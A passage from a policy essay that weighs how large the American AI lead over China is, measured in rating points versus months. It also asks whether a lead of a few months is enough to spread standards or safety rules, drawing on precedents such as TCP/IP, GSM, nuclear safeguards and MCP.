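Arena is also the source of the best-known figure for the gap between the two countries. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in Arena's ratings that March, as the Global Times reports. Visitors to Arena see two answers without knowing which models wrote them and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. If the leader has a rating of 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and under the usual chess formula the leader should win

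1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) = about 56 percent

of the votes. The percentage itself means very little. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave all the predicted votes unchanged, but the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent.

Scores also bunch together when a test is too easy. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview both scored at least 95 percent on all three sets of competition mathematics. But on an unpublished test that involved rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80 percent. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that the gap on another test, LiveBench, fell from 15 percent early in the year to 3 percent in October. The gap measured in months changed much less over that time.

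Estimates of a lead in months depend on how it is measured. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January 2026. It also finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points takes nearly seven months. Both figures can be right because progress comes in jumps. An open model may match a closed developer's February release but be far below its April release. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains that the estimate depends on whether one compares the follower with the model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through them all.

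A lead of the same number of months can also represent more progress at one time than at another. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was six months behind, a smaller gap than before, but added that "the months are denser now".

The gap in computing power is much larger. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China does. This hasn't produced a correspondingly long lead, partly because each doubling of computing power improves a model by only a limited amount and partly because followers can skip experiments that the leader has shown to be useless. Computing power also determines how many customers a company can serve, so it may matter more for spreading a default than for having the best model.

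Customers don't always want the best model, however. AISI estimated that one long run of its network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. A developer in Nairobi may reasonably choose V4 Pro for most work. China's models could therefore be half a year behind in ability and still have more developers building on them in some countries.

### How long earlier rivals took to adopt a rule

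The following table gives the time from a rule's first use until a main rival adopted it. It leaves out how long anyone spent negotiating.

| Rule or standard | First use | Adoption by a main rival | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP | The ARPANET switches, January 1983 | Britain's academic network, which had planned to use OSI, carries it by January 1992 | About 9 years |
| GSM | First commercial call, July 1991 | Two large American carriers begin replacing their own system, 2001 | About 10 years |
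| Reactor safeguards | First American agreement, May 1955 | The Soviet Union begins to support them for others, 1963, and offers some of its own plants, 1982 | About 8 and 27 years |
| MCP | Release, November 2024 | OpenAI announces support, spring 2025; Huawei reportedly builds it into a platform, September 2026 | Under 8 months and about 22 months |

The choice of dates makes some difference. Counting TCP/IP from 1973, when work on it began, would add ten years. The table also includes only rules that rivals adopted, so it makes adoption look more likely than it is.

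Eight to ten years is about 15 times as long as the current American lead in AI. By this comparison, only MCP was quick enough to fit within that lead, and only among American companies. But MCP is poor evidence that a lead helps, because Anthropic had no clear lead over OpenAI when it released the protocol.

The comparison also understates the leader's advantage in one respect. The American lead is seven months, and Chinese models have been roughly that far behind for more than three years. If the gap stays the same, the United States will still be ahead after ten years, though others will be able to offer any particular ability seven months after it does.

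A government that refuses an American condition can therefore expect a similar model from China a few months later. If the best American model saves a ministry 100 hours of work a week and the best Chinese one saves 80, the ministry will accept conditions that take up to 20 hours a week to meet. If progress speeds up and the Chinese model, still seven months behind, saves only half as much as the American one, the ministry will accept conditions that take up to 50 hours.

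### Why a few months might be enough

Adopting a software rule doesn't require rebuilding roads or power stations, so a company can add a protocol to its products in weeks. People who build on those products then have a reason to keep it. By the earlier head-start calculation, a few months could be plenty if millions of developers chose a default during that time and had little preference among the options.

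A more ambitious argument is that a small lead will grow because AI will speed up AI research, but the lead could grow in capability without growing in time. Suppose American and Chinese models both improve by one point a month, and the American models are seven points, or seven months, ahead. Once the American models are good enough to double the pace of American research, they gain 14 points in seven months while the Chinese models gain seven, so the gap grows to 14 points. The Chinese models have then reached the level at which the American pace doubled, and they also start improving by two points a month. The gap stays at 14 points, which is still seven months at the new pace.

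Faster research thus makes a lead more valuable without necessarily making it longer. The lead grows only if the follower can't speed up its research in the same way. That might happen if automated research needs huge numbers of chips, since American companies could then run many more automated researchers than Chinese companies could.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for using such a lead. In what he calls an "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, moving fast and restricting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same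 terms than by competing. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar proposal that year in *Situational Awareness*. Under his plan, the United States and its allies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with a broad group of countries, including some that aren't democracies, and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, these countries would not build their own, and would accept safety commitments and limits on uses with military potential. He models this on Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also thinks a lead of two years rather than two months could be decisive for safety, so he would probably find seven months uncomfortably short.

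The nuclear precedent supports only part of these plans, because the Soviet Union, the main rival, came to support safeguards mostly for its own reasons. Amodei's plan also depends on military superiority, which is much closer to a decisive strategic advantage than to a modest lead. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which aren't connected to networks. They add that a country expecting to lose its deterrent might attack before that happened.

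China's response to Amodei's more recent ideas has also been discouraging. In September 2026 he called for slowing AI development, cooperating with China and continuing to limit chip sales to it. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". China may have rejected the offer because, at seven months behind, it does not feel far enough behind to need it.

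### Why a few months might be too short

Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge about AI is "leaky", so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but competitors now knew that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

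Competitors can also copy a model more directly through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese developers that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that engineers can't easily write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and people changing jobs.

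Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries that drop safety rules to win are giving up lasting protection for an advantage that disappears in months. He cites Stanford's finding that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in 13 months. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it measures a gap in scores rather than in time. A year later the Arena gap was 2.7 percent, and by Epoch's and CAISI's measures Chinese models were still several months behind. Abiri is right that rivals soon match any particular ability, but the leader has so far kept producing new ones.

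Low switching costs are a more serious problem for the leader. Arbel and Tokson see few network effects in AI products, and think users increasingly treat models as interchangeable. Every few months a new generation gives customers a reason to compare models again, as each generation of mobile phones did for operators. If Arbel and Tokson are right, having the best model one spring does little to keep customers the next. This applies less to protocols such as MCP, which have strong network effects and have stayed in use while the models connected to them changed several times. An American company's interface may therefore outlast its lead much more easily than its model would.

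Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improvement would preserve a short lead. In most technologies, further progress gets harder, and they expect chips, factories and electricity to limit AI progress. In the example above, suppose the leader's gains fall to half a point a month, and the follower later goes through the same slowdown. A seven-month lead is then only three and a half points, and the follower has less reason to accept the leader's terms than it had at the start.

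None of this makes it easier to enforce a rule that rivals gain by breaking. A developer can quickly copy a competitor's safety tests and still release a model that fails them. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said of an agreement with China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". If he is right about verification, even a five-year lead wouldn't solve the problem, although it would make a rival's violations less dangerous for the leader.

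### Evidence that would favour each side

A crackdown on distillation may soon show how much Chinese developers depend on copying. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that they could fall up to nine months behind because of the crackdown, export controls and problems with their chips. If the gap widens once copying becomes harder, the leader can probably lengthen its lead by protecting its models better. If the gap stays at six or seven months, Chinese developers must be doing more of the work themselves. Chip controls are getting stricter at the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much each cause contributed.

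The effect of automated research should show up in the same measurements. If the gap grew from seven months to 12 or more after American companies had automated much of their research, that would be strong evidence that small leads can become large ones. A bigger gap in points alone would not be strong evidence, because in the example above the gap in points grows even though the lead gets no longer in months.

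For technical standards, the most informative test would be a Chinese company developing a protocol as good as MCP. If the company still used MCP because its foreign customers did, the short American lead would have had a lasting effect. If Alibaba and Huawei switched to their own protocol and kept their foreign customers, MCP's quick adoption would look much less important. Alibaba has so far moved towards the shared system, and in October 2026 the foundation that oversees MCP announced an Alibaba project for running agents in isolation.

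Signing a safety rule is easy, so safety rules need a harder test. It would be impressive if a leading Chinese developer held back a profitable model because it had failed a test that American developers designed. The Associated Press quotes a social media account linked to Chinese state media as saying that serious talks can begin only after the United States shows that safety rules work equally well on its own companies. Washington could make such rules binding at home first to find out whether Beijing means this. If China still refused to discuss its own rules, the United States would have gained very little on safety from its seven-month lead.
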